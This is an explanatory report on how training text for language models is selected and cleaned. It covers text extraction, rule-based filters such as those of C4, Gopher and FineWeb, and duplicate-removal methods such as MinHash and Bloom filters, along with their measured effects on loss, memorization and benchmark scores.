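# Data selection and cleaning for training language models: methods and their effect on downstream performance

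## What is data selection, and how is its effect measured?

Data selection is the choice of which text to train a language model on. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from very large collections of text. Developers usually discard most of the text they gather. Data cleaning is a related task that removes or repairs defective text, such as menus, garbled characters and repeated copies. In practice, one sequence of programs does both, and researchers judge the resulting data by training a model on it and testing that model.

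Language models are trained in stages. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. During this stage, the model learns to predict the next token of general text, mostly web pages. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all the stages for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their pretraining stage used 5.9 trillion tokens. One of the instruction datasets used later, an expanded version of Tülu 3, has 1.6 billion tokens, less than a three-thousandth as many.

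Most open pretraining datasets come from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that has been growing since 2007. Few developers train on it unprocessed. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens from it. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, they note that the archive contains a lot of boilerplate, gibberish and duplicated text, and suggest that such text harms models because hardly anyone uses a model to produce it. Every token also takes the same computation to train on, so in a run of fixed length, a cookie notice displaces a paragraph from which the model could have learned more. But pretraining typically makes only one pass or a few passes over its data, so a filter that removes too much leaves too little to train on.

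### From web page to training text

Most pipelines share the same steps, though the order varies a little. Text extraction pulls the readable text out of a page's HTML, ideally without the navigation bars. In language identification, a small classifier, often built with the fastText library, estimates the language of each document, and the developer keeps those in the wanted languages. Hand-written rules then remove documents with recognizable defects, such as too few words, too many symbols, repeated lines or an address on a blocklist of spam sites. Duplicate removal takes out exact copies and then near copies, such as the same article under different page headers. In quality scoring, a model scores each remaining document, and the developer keeps those above a threshold. Mixing comes last and sets the proportions of web pages, code, scientific papers and other sources.

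Ettinger and colleagues published counts for most of these steps. They started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. Rules and an English filter removed 84.6%, leaving about 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion, and deleting near copies left 9.8 billion. A third pass, aimed at repeated passages inside documents, left 9.7 billion. Two classifiers then sorted these into 480 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 20 quality levels.

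To choose the mix, the team trained many tiny models with 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), each on a different mix of 3 billion tokens. They fitted a regression to predict test results from the proportions in each mix, then chose the mix with the best predicted score. Within each web topic, they drew more heavily on the higher quality levels, using at most seven copies of the best text. The final training text drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of the original number.

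Another team can keep much more of nearly the same raw material. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) reports that its filters reduced 248.4 billion documents to 23.6 billion, removing 90.5%. For languages other than English, the first step, language identification, can remove nearly all documents. In *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German model, this step left 0.83% of the 2.3 billion documents in one Common Crawl snapshot, and the remaining filters reduced that to 0.16%.

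These are shares of documents, and documents differ in length. For shares of tokens, the clearest case comes from Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They ran several filters over the same random sample of Common Crawl, about 670 million tokens:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% |
| Rule against repetition | 45.3% |
| At least two common English words ("the", "of" and so on) | 50.4% |
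| Reproduction of RefinedWeb | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% |

RefinedWeb is a 2023 dataset that relies on rules and duplicate removal. Its reproduction applies the first three filters in the table and others like them. If those three removed text independently, only about 6% would survive them. Since 13% survives the longer list, the filters must remove much of the same text. DCLM-Baseline adds duplicate removal and a quality classifier. Its published version holds 3.8 trillion tokens from a pool of 240 trillion, or 1.6%. The 2.1% figure may be higher because it comes from a smaller sample, which contains fewer copies of any given page.

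### Pool, unique tokens and training tokens

Reports on datasets quote three token counts that are easy to confuse. The pool size is the number of tokens in the candidate text before a selection step. The unique token count is the number left after that step, counting each text once. The training token count is the total number processed in training, so a text used four times counts four times.

The Olmo 3 training mix differed from the data it was drawn from in both size and proportions. What the team calls the pool had already been filtered by rules and deduplicated, and it held 9.31 trillion tokens. The training mix held 5.93 trillion. The web portion shrank from 8.14 to 4.51 trillion tokens, while code grew from 137 to 409 billion and mathematical web pages from 34 to 152 billion because the team repeated them. Because of this repetition, the ratio of the two totals, about two-thirds,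 is not the share of the pool used in training.

The three counts fit into one formula. If a filter keeps a share $s$ of a pool of $P$ tokens, and training runs for $D$ tokens drawn evenly from what is left, the number of epochs, or full passes over the data, is

$$E = \frac{D}{sP}.$$

A stricter filter causes no repetition as long as $E$ stays below 1. Above 1, removing more data means the model trains on the same text more times.

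How large $D$ should be depends on the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in the run. The usual approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

with $N$ the number of parameters. Each parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and in four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust it. For a given $C$ one can train a large model on few tokens or a small one on many. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022, in work known by the name of its model, Chinchilla, that about 20 tokens per parameter is close to the best split. Under that rule $C \approx 120N^2$, so doubling the model takes twice the text and four times the compute.

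Developers now use far more than 20 training tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was trained on roughly 850 tokens per parameter, and Mohri and colleagues use 600 in their projections, following DeepSeek V4. This ratio limits how strict a filter can be. Without repetition, the 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline would be enough to train a model of 190 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, but only about 6 billion at 600.

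### What a fair comparison holds fixed

An ablation is an experiment that changes one thing, here the training data, between otherwise identical models. Published comparisons of datasets often also varied the model's architecture or compute, so a better result could not be attributed to the data alone. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), usually abbreviated DCLM, set up a common testbed to remove this ambiguity. It provides a pool of 240 trillion tokens, all from Common Crawl data from before 2023. Participants pick one of five scales, build a training set, and train a model with a recipe fixed for that scale. In the filtering track, they must select the training set from a random part of the pool, whose size is fixed for each scale. In the mixing track, they may add outside sources.

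| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412M | 8.2B | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 469B |
| 1B-1x | 1.4B | 28.8B | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.64T |
| 3B-1x | 2.8B | 55.9B | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 3.18T |
| 7B-1x | 6.9B | 138B | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 7.85T |
| 7B-2x | 6.9B | 276B | 1.1 × 10²² | 15.7T |

The label 1x stands for 20 tokens per parameter and 2x for 40. At every scale in the table, the pool is about 57 times as large as the training budget, so a participant can discard 98% of the text and still have enough for a full run without repetition. The testbed therefore measures how good the selected text is when text is plentiful, and provides little evidence about the harm a strict filter does when text is scarce.

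Li and colleagues test each finished model on 53 downstream tasks, such as MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from many school and university subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a passage). The main summary score, CORE, averages the 22 tasks that give a steady signal even for small models. Each accuracy $a$ is rescaled to $(a-c)/(1-c)$, where $c$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and this report multiplies the result by 100. On a test with four options, 25% correct becomes 0 and 62.5% becomes 50. Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments this way, but they acknowledge that they could not sufficiently explore how much scores vary between repeated runs on the same data.

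In the FineWeb ablations, Penedo and colleagues put more effort into that last point and less into scale. They trained only 1.71-billion-parameter models, using about 28 billion tokens to test a filter and 350 billion for some tests of duplicate removal and to confirm cumulative gains. For each version of the dataset, they trained two models with different random starting weights and different random samples of the data, then averaged the scores. They chose eight benchmarks on which scores varied little between samples, rose steadily during training and were above chance for models of this size.

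Some noise remains. The team cut large benchmarks to 1,000 questions, which alone gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points on one test at an accuracy near 50% (less for the difference between two models that answer the same questions). They also tested each filter on top of those already adopted, so its measured gain is specific to its position in the pipeline. As in DCLM, more text was available than training used, since 350 billion tokens are just over 2% of FineWeb.

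### Why loss and benchmark accuracy can disagree

The alternative to benchmarks is to measure loss, the average error in predicting the next token of some held-out text that the model has not trained on. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of this number. Lower is better for both.

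Loss is a much smoother measure than accuracy because every token contributes to it, whereas accuracy changes only when the right answer overtakes the best wrong one. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.2 while a wrong option stays at 0.3, it has improved but still scores zero on that question. Small models spend much of their training in this state. Ettinger and colleagues dropped some benchmarks altogether, including the yes-or-no test BoolQ, on which models tended to swing between answering mostly yes and mostly no. For small experiments, they replace accuracy with bits per byte on the correct answers, which is the negative log probability of the right answer, in bits, divided by the answer's length in bytes.

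*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives a rough idea of how noisy benchmark accuracy is at 150 million parameters. A difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only one or two percentage points of mean accuracy, and the configuration with the lowest loss came second on the benchmarks. On that evidence, loss seems the better measure, and Mohri and colleagues chose it as their main one for this reason.

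A more serious problem than noise is that loss depends on the text used to measure it, and a filter changes which kinds of text the model predicts well. FineWeb-Edu consists of the 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb, that a classifier rated educational. In ablations with 1.71-billion-parameter models trained on 350 billion tokens, FineWeb-Edu models scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on the school science questions of ARC, compared with 33% and 46% for FineWeb models. Yet the FineWeb models generally had lower perplexity on broad web text and on forums such as Reddit and 4chan, while the FineWeb-Edu models did better on Wikipedia, academic papers and code. Comparing the datasets only by loss on ordinary web pages would therefore have favored FineWeb, despite its lower scores on MMLU and ARC.

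Changing the held-out text can reverse the ranking of two datasets, even when the models stay the same. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed models trained on two web-based datasets, C4 and RedPajama. The RedPajama models reached good scores sooner on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, when scores were plotted against perplexity on C4, but the C4 models did when scores were plotted against perplexity on computer code. Across 46 tasks from the same earlier work, accuracy improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18, or 39%. That figure probably overstates the problem somewhat, because a trend can disappear when the models span too narrow a range of loss, as the paper shows for BoolQ in a second set of models.

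A quality classifier learns from a reference set, a small collection of examples treated as good. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that, with some reference sets, stricter filtering raised benchmark scores but worsened the model's loss on the reference set itself. This is surprising because one would expect a stricter threshold to make the training text more like that set.

Other work finds that validation loss and downstream results agree closely. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs with different model sizes and different ways of expanding a dataset all fell on a single curve from validation loss to downstream results. The findings probably differ because of what varied between the runs. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that models with similar loss on the same pretraining data have similar losses on many downstream tasks, almost regardless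 of architecture or training settings, but that changing the pretraining data shifts this relation. Held-out loss is therefore a safe guide for comparing two model designs on one dataset, but a much less safe one for comparing two filters, because filtering changes the pretraining data.

Loss on held-out text is more informative when the text resembles the intended use. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) found that, for models with 510 million parameters, loss on the text of benchmark tasks tracked accuracy on other, unseen tasks closely, and much better than average loss on general pretraining sources did.

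## What do text extraction and rule-based cleaning contribute?

Data selection can start with choosing which pages to download. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, simulated a crawler that samples three pages from each host (roughly, each website) and then downloads more from the hosts whose samples a quality classifier scores highest. Per download, it collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages as a crawler that explored every host to the same depth, though the advantage fell to 1.7 times with larger budgets. Most developers do not have this choice because they start from pages Common Crawl has already downloaded.

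Common Crawl distributes each page as raw HTML in WARC files and as plain text from a simple automatic conversion in WET files. Using the WET text saves work, but it mixes menus and advertisements with the article. For this reason, *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) extracted text from the HTML instead, as FineWeb and DCLM later did.

### Getting the text out of HTML

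Large open datasets mostly rely on three free extraction tools. JusText cuts a page into blocks and labels each one as content or boilerplate, based on its length, how much of it is link text and how many common words such as "the" it contains. Trafilatura also uses hand-written rules, but it is designed to keep lists, tables and comments, and it can fall back on jusText. Resiliparse applies simpler rules, based on HTML tags and text patterns, in fast C++ code.

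Extracting text from the original HTML gives better results than using Common Crawl's ready-made WET text. When the DCLM team trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 28.8 billion tokens, the CORE score was 24.5 with trafilatura, 24.1 with resiliparse and 20.7 with WET text. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues also found that trafilatura did better than WET text in one of their 28-billion-token tests, which used almost no other filtering.

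The difference in benchmark scores between models trained on text extracted by trafilatura and by resiliparse is probably noise. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) trained three models on text from each tool at the same DCLM scale. On a revised version of CORE, the resiliparse models averaged 28.3 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the trafilatura models averaged 28.6 with a standard deviation of 1.0. Developers have therefore chosen extractors for other reasons, according to Freeburg's *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026). DCLM used resiliparse because it ran eight times faster than trafilatura, and Nvidia used jusText for its Nemotron-CC dataset because it yielded 28.6% more high-quality tokens.

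The three tools produce different datasets despite their similar scores. Li and colleagues ran them on the same raw pages and then applied DCLM's filters and duplicate removal to each version. Of the pages that survived in at least one version, only 39% survived in more than one. Later filters work on the extracted text, so a leftover menu or a missing paragraph can cause a filter to reject a page.

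This suggests that an easy way to get more text is to run all three tools and keep every page that survives with any of them. The table gives the results for 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 276 billion tokens. "Top 11%" means that the quality classifier keeps the highest-scoring 11% of documents.

| Training data | Tokens available | CORE (revised) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse, top 11% | 386B | 47.4 | 52.9 |
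| Resiliparse, top 18% | 650B | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| All three tools, top 11% of each | 565B | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| All three tools, top 11% of resiliparse and 15% of the others | 662B | 47.6 | 50.8 |

The last row has 71% more text than the first and about the same CORE score. Its MMLU score is two points lower, which could be noise in single runs, but loosening the resiliparse threshold to get a similar amount of text lowered MMLU by more than five points. Some of the extra text consists of near copies that the separate rounds of duplicate removal missed. A further round cut the combined datasets by 7–8%, leaving up to 58% more text.

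None of the runs in the table needed to repeat text, so the extra tokens could not help. To test scarcer text, the team trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on about 100 tokens per parameter, using smaller and smaller samples of the raw pages. In these runs the combined datasets gave better scores, and their lead grew as the samples shrank.

The choice of tool matters much more for pages with tables or code. JusText tends to delete tables altogether. The same team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens, a fifth of them from web pages with data tables, and tested the models on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about tables. They scored 11.9% with resiliparse, 3.7% with trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText. A model trained on twice as many tokens, but none from these pages, scored 1.1%.

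To test extraction on code, the team changed the data used for the last 200 billion tokens of a 7-billion-parameter model's training. Adding web pages with code raised the average score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from 22.5% to 25.0% when resiliparse extracted the text and to 24.0% with trafilatura. The score fell to 21.4% with jusText, which often drops the code itself. These differences would barely show in a general benchmark average. Extraction tools based on language models may do better still. Freeburg cites one that beat trafilatura by 1.08 points across thirteen benchmarks.

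### The classic rules

Most later cleaning rules derive from two sets, one from 2019 and one from 2021. The first comes from C4, a dataset that Google researchers made from the WET text of the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. They kept a line only if it had at least three words and ended in a period, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark (*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, 2019). They also deleted any line containing the word "Javascript", since many pages carry a warning to enable it.

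Other C4 rules discard a whole page if it has fewer than five sentences, contains the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", or uses any word from a public list of obscene terms. They also discard any page with a curly bracket, because curly brackets are common in program code and rare in prose.

The second set comes from DeepMind's Gopher model, whose training data is called MassiveText. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) gives these limits for web documents:

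| Property of the document | Limit |
|---|---|
| Length | 50 to 100,000 words |
| Mean word length | 3 to 10 characters |
| Hash signs per word, or ellipses per word | At most 0.1 |
| Lines that start with a bullet point | At most 90% |
| Lines that end in an ellipsis | At most 30% |
| Words with at least one letter | At least 80% |
| Words from the list *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* | At least 2 |
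| Duplicate lines, and duplicate paragraphs | At most 30% of lines or paragraphs, and 20% of characters |
| Most frequent phrase of 2, 3 or 4 words | At most 20%, 18% or 16% of characters |
| All repeated phrases of 5 to 10 words | At most 15% of characters for 5 words, falling to 10% for 10 |

The limits are loose enough that ordinary prose easily meets them. They filter out outliers such as lists of search keywords, which rarely contain "the" or "of", and pages that repeat the same phrase many times.

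RefinedWeb combines the Gopher rules with corrections to individual lines. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues deleted lines that were mainly uppercase, purely numerical or only one word long, as well as counters such as "3 likes". They also cut phrases such as "Read more..." from lines of up to ten words. They dropped any document that lost more than 5% of its content to these corrections. Language identification and the earlier steps had left 48% of Common Crawl's documents, and the rules cut that to 23%. The RefinedWeb paper gives neither the full list of phrases nor a threshold for "mainly" uppercase, as *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes, so nobody can reproduce the line rules exactly from it.

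DeepMind tested the Gopher rules by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on 5-gigabyte samples, or about 1.2 billion tokens. Applying the rules to unfiltered text sharply lowered the loss on three held-out datasets. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues applied the Gopher limits unchanged, together with an English filter and a blocklist of adult sites. This filtering raised the benchmark scores of models trained on 28 billion tokens, but the experiment did not separate the effect of the rules from that of the English filter.

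### One page under four sets of rules

An invented recipe page, for example, has 20 lines and about 320 words of extracted text. Seven lines are paragraphs of around 40 words, each ending in a period. The other 13 are shorter than 30 characters and have no closing punctuation. They are the title, a counter reading "3 likes", the headings "Ingredients" and "Method", eight ingredients such as "500 g rye flour", and the words "Share this recipe".

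The page passes every Gopher test. About 97% of its words contain a letter, no line repeats, and only 40% of its lines would start with a bullet point even if every ingredient had one.

C4's punctuation rule deletes all 13 short lines, leaving seven paragraphs of baking instructions with no ingredients. If the extractor had also kept any of the page's script containing a curly bracket, C4 would have discarded the whole page.

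RefinedWeb's corrections remove the counter, the two one-word headings, and possibly "Share this recipe". These make up at most seven words, or about 2% of the text, so the rest of the page stays.

FineWeb has three rules of its own, which test how many lines end in punctuation, how much of the text is in duplicated lines, and how many lines are shorter than 30 characters. The recipe page passes all three. Punctuation ends 35% of its lines, and the rule requires more than 12%. None of its text is in duplicated lines, and 65% of its lines are short, just under the limit of 67%. FineWeb therefore keeps the page, including the ingredients. If the recipe had two more ingredients, 15 of 22 lines would be short, or 68%, and FineWeb would remove the whole page.

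### How FineWeb chose its rules

Raffel and colleagues wrote C4's rules after looking at the text. Penedo and colleagues wanted a more systematic method, but they began by testing C4's rules, because models trained on C4 still beat theirs on HellaSwag. They applied the rules to the snapshot C4 came from and trained each model on 28 billion tokens.

C4's punctuation rule gave the largest single gain on HellaSwag but removed about 30% of the tokens. The curly-bracket rule removed 2.8% and a text-length rule removed 4.3%, each for a small gain. All of C4's rules except the punctuation rule together removed only about 7% and performed better than the punctuation rule alone. The team adopted this combination.

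Two ways of removing duplicates from a 2013 snapshot had happened to produce text of visibly different quality, so the team compared the two versions to find new filtering rules. They computed more than 50 statistics for the documents in each version, such as the number of lines, the average word length and the amount of repetition. Where the distributions differed clearly, they set thresholds to remove documents in the range that was more common in the worse version. For example, documents in which fewer than 12% of lines end in punctuation were much more common in the worse version.

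This produced 16 candidate rules. The team tested each one in the same way and kept three:

| Discard a document if | Tokens removed | Average accuracy with this rule alone |
|---|---|---|
| At most 12% of lines end in punctuation | 10.14% | 42.85% |
| At least 10% of characters are in duplicated lines | 12.47% | 42.78% |
| At least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters | 3.73% | 42.65% |

Together the three rules remove about 22% of tokens and raise the average score by about one percentage point. The paper's appendix and main text differ on two figures that matter for reproducing the rules. The appendix gives the duplicated-line limit as 1%, not 10%, and the share removed by the short-line rule as 3.37%.

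It is unclear how much better these three rules are than the 13 rejected candidates. All 16 scores lie between 42.03% and 42.93%. A rejected rule on average line length scored highest, in a version that removed only half as many tokens as the full rule. The full rule scored 42.12%. These two versions of one rule differ by 0.8 points, nearly the whole range, so the exact ranking probably reflects a good deal of chance. The evidence for combining the three rules is stronger, because scores rose after each major step of the pipeline in the 350-billion-token runs too.

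Removing more text did not reliably improve results. A strict limit on repeated short phrases discarded 56.7% of the tokens, and training on the rest gave a score of 42.58%. A rule against lines with very few words discarded 2.5% of the tokens and led to a slightly higher score.

### What the rules remove by mistake

Rule-based cleaning affects program code most. The curly-bracket rule removes any page with a snippet of JavaScript, Java or C, and lines of code seldom end in a period. The FineWeb documentation says the dataset probably contains little code and recommends adding code from other sources. It also suggests adding Wikipedia separately, since other versions may be better formatted than the one in FineWeb.

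Lists and headings often lack closing punctuation too. Freeburg points out that C4's rule deletes practically every heading, and that the 2020 paper introducing The Pile, another early dataset, called the rule "too aggressive".

Rule-based filters can remove poems and songs. A haiku is shorter than Gopher's minimum of 50 words, and a poem with short lines fails FineWeb's 30-character rule for line length. A song with three four-line verses and a four-line chorus sung three times has 24 lines. Eight of them, or 33%, repeat earlier lines, which exceeds Gopher's limit of 30%.

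Penedo, Malartic and colleagues found that word lists like C4's can easily block medical and legal pages by mistake. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes a public version of C4 made without the word list, for users who want to keep those pages.

Some of these losses look avoidable. FineWeb tested and rejected a version of the punctuation rule that spares documents in which no line ends in punctuation, as in many lists and code listings. This exception cut the share of tokens removed from 10.1% to 5.8%, and average accuracy fell by only 0.13 points, well within the noise. So keeping over 40% of the tokens the rule removes seems to do little harm to benchmark scores. None of the eight benchmarks tests programming or verse, so the scores could not have reflected any benefit from keeping such text.

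Several newer pipelines have loosened the rules. FineWeb's punctuation rule is much milder than C4's. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites made up mostly of machine-generated text, adapts the rules of the open dataset Dolma, which discards a document if more than half its lines lack end punctuation. *DeGenTWeb* deletes the unpunctuated lines but keeps the document, since the original rule removed many valid texts because of footers and other boilerplate. *MAP-Neo* (2024) allows up to 40% of a document's words to contain no letters, twice Gopher's limit, but lowers the maximum length from 100,000 words to 10,000.

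Other languages need different word lists. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual successor to FineWeb, counted word frequencies in each language and took every word above a set frequency, because the number of very common words varies by language. German, for instance, uses "der", "die" and "das" where English uses "the". *FineWeb2* kept Gopher's minimum of two such words per document.

Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) relied less on rules when building Nemotron-CC, and also used several quality classifiers and rewritten text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens of their best data scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than one trained on DCLM data, but we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from dropping rules. Rules also let bad text through, so in *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) had a language model label individual lines instead.

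Gopher's limits are still in use. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that applies Gopher's thresholds for length, symbols and common words unchanged, then adds a stricter test that requires common words to make up at least 20% of a document. Many tables, lists and code listings will not pass this test.

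## What does removing duplicates do?

A page can pass every cleaning rule and still appear in a dataset thousands of times. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word advertising sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, although C4's makers had already removed repeated passages. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open 65-billion-parameter model, mentions several kinds of duplicates, including templates that can appear millions of times, well-regarded articles that other sites repost, and pages that Common Crawl downloads again in later crawls. Whether deduplication helps seems to depend largely on which kind it removes.

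### Finding exact copies

The method that needs the least computation is to compute a hash of each document, a short number that is always the same for the same text. Two documents with equal hashes are almost certainly identical, so a program can compare numbers instead of texts. But two documents that differ only in a date have different hashes.

A Bloom filter can check smaller pieces of text for repeats using little memory. It is a long row of bits, all 0 at first. For each piece of text, several hash functions pick positions in the row, and the bits there are set to 1. If all the bits for a new piece are already 1, the piece is probably a repeat. The filter never misses a repeat, but it sometimes marks new text as one.

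DCLM's version checks every run of 13 tokens and deletes a paragraph or a whole document when more than 80% of its runs are repeats. The filter wrongly flags about 1% of new runs as repeats, which does little harm because a deletion requires many matches. If 60 of a document's 100 runs are real repeats, the chance that it is wrongly deleted is below one in 100 million.

A suffix array finds repeated passages of any length. To build one, a program joins all documents into one string and sorts every ending of that string alphabetically. For "banana", the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Endings that start with the same text, such as "ana" and "anana", end up side by side, so one pass down the list finds every repeat. Lee and colleagues used this method to cut repeated passages of at least 50 tokens while keeping the rest of each document.

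### Finding near copies

Two copies of an article often differ in a date or a menu. MinHash, the standard method for such cases, compares the sets of five-word sequences (5-grams) in two documents, $A$ and $B$, by their Jaccard similarity:

$$s = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

In a text of about 1,000 words, replacing one word changes five 5-grams and leaves $s$ at 0.99. Replacing 20 scattered words lowers $s$ to about 0.82.

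Computing $s$ for every pair among billions of documents is impractical, so MinHash estimates it. A hash function gives each 5-gram an effectively random number, and the program stores only the smallest number for each document. For any two documents, each distinct 5-gram across both is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two stored numbers match exactly when that 5-gram appears in both documents, so the probability of a match is $s$.

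For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used 112 hash functions in 14 buckets of 8. Two documents match if all 8 numbers agree in at least one bucket. One bucket agrees with probability $s^8$, so all 14 fail with probability $(1-s^8)^{14}$, and the probability of a match is

$$P = 1-(1-s^8)^{14}.$$

Lee and colleagues, and later the makers of RefinedWeb, used 450 buckets of 20. The same reasoning gives these values:

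| Similarity $s$ | 14 buckets of 8 | 450 buckets of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | 99.96% | over 99.99% |

The larger setup has a sharper cutoff but needs 80 times as many hashes. After matching, the program groups documents into clusters and keeps one from each. If documents A and B both match C, all three join one cluster, even when A and B don't match each other.

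Semantic deduplication looks for documents that mean the same thing in different words. A small model turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and the program deletes documents whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction. The best-known version, SemDeDup, groups the embeddings into clusters and compares documents only within each cluster.

*MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes small models for phones and similar devices, combines two of these methods. The developers used hashes to find and delete exact copies, then deleted near copies whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.92 (1 means the same direction). The two steps removed 11.6% of the pool's tokens, mostly overlap between datasets derived from Common Crawl.

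### Effects on memorization and loss

The claim that deduplication improves language models goes back largely to Lee and colleagues, who trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original C4, a version without near-duplicate documents (3% of the total), and a version without repeated passages (7% of tokens). Each model then generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one epoch of training, 1.9% of the output from the model trained on the original C4 was in passages of at least 50 tokens copied word for word from the training data. The figure was 0.19% for the model trained without near-duplicate documents and 0.14% for the one trained without repeated passages.

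This tenfold reduction is the best-supported result in the paper. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed it in further tests of the same models, and noted that any deduplication method fast enough to run on hundreds of gigabytes of data will miss some duplicates.

The evidence that the models improved in other ways is weaker. On held-out C4 text without duplicates, all the models had similar perplexity. On Wikipedia, removing repeated passages lowered the large model's perplexity by almost 3 points, compared with random variation of about 1 point among smaller models. Lee and colleagues did not test the models on downstream tasks or look for harm from deduplication.

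Later experiments in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from repetition by keeping repeated documents at 10% of the training tokens and varying only the number of copies. Repeating many documents a few times did little damage, and repeating a few documents thousands of times usually did less damage than an intermediate number of copies. For a model with 344 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, about 155 copies of each document did the most damage. With that many copies, the model's loss was no better than a model without repeats would reach with 67% of the compute.

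This is probably because a model can memorize a tiny set using little of its capacity, while a medium-sized set takes up much more. The most harmful number of copies fell as models grew, from about 1,400 at 34 million parameters. Extending the fitted trend to 7 billion parameters gives about eight copies, but a model that size is 20 times larger than any tested. The 67% figure is also rough because it comes from a curve fitted to six training runs.

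What counts as a duplicate may also depend on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared how training on a document and training on its translation would change a model's parameters. In weak models, the two changes were often no more alike than those from two unrelated English documents, but in stronger models they were clearly more alike. A strong model may therefore gain less from a second version of the same content.

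Larger datasets also contain more pairs of very similar documents. Among 192 million documents from a deduplicated FineWeb-Edu, such pairs were more common than the trend in smaller samples predicted. Researchers who rely on small test runs could therefore underestimate the harm from duplicates. Kazdan and colleagues could check this only indirectly, by training models of up to 344 million parameters on data with repeated exact copies. In those tests, the harm grew with model size.

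### Effects on benchmark scores

In the DCLM testbed, removing duplicates improved benchmark scores modestly. The models had 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on 28 billion tokens from a rule-filtered pool of 76 billion. The benchmark score, CORE, was 24.7 without deduplication. It was 25.6 after MinHash removed 18% of the tokens, 26.6 after suffix arrays removed 33%, and 26.8 after the Bloom filter removed 26%. Repeated runs at this scale can differ by about a point, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

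Models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 276 billion tokens, scored 45.3 when the data was deduplicated with a Bloom filter and 45.5 when it was deduplicated with MinHash followed by suffix arrays. The DCLM team chose the Bloom filter because it handles very large datasets more easily.

The settings of a deduplication method can matter more than the choice of method. When the Bloom filter could delete paragraphs as short as five tokens, the MMLU score fell from 44.3 to 32.5, although these runs also divided the data differently. A filter with this setting removes lines like "1 stick of butter" from a recipe because other recipes contain them too.

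SemDeDup did not help in a similar test. It scored 27.1, compared with 27.5 for the text before deduplication, a difference well within the noise.

### Why FineWeb kept duplicates between crawls

Penedo and colleagues expected that removing duplicates from the whole dataset at once would give the best results. They applied MinHash to all 96 crawls, starting with the newest and comparing each older crawl with all the newer ones. This removed as much as 90% of the text in the oldest crawls and cut the dataset from 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. But 1.71-billion-parameter models trained on 350 billion of these tokens scored hardly any better than models trained without deduplication, and far below models trained on RefinedWeb.

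To find out why, the team looked at one crawl from late 2013. Global deduplication had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. The team deduplicated the removed text by itself, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on that text and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text did better. Reading samples, the team found more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text in the kept text.

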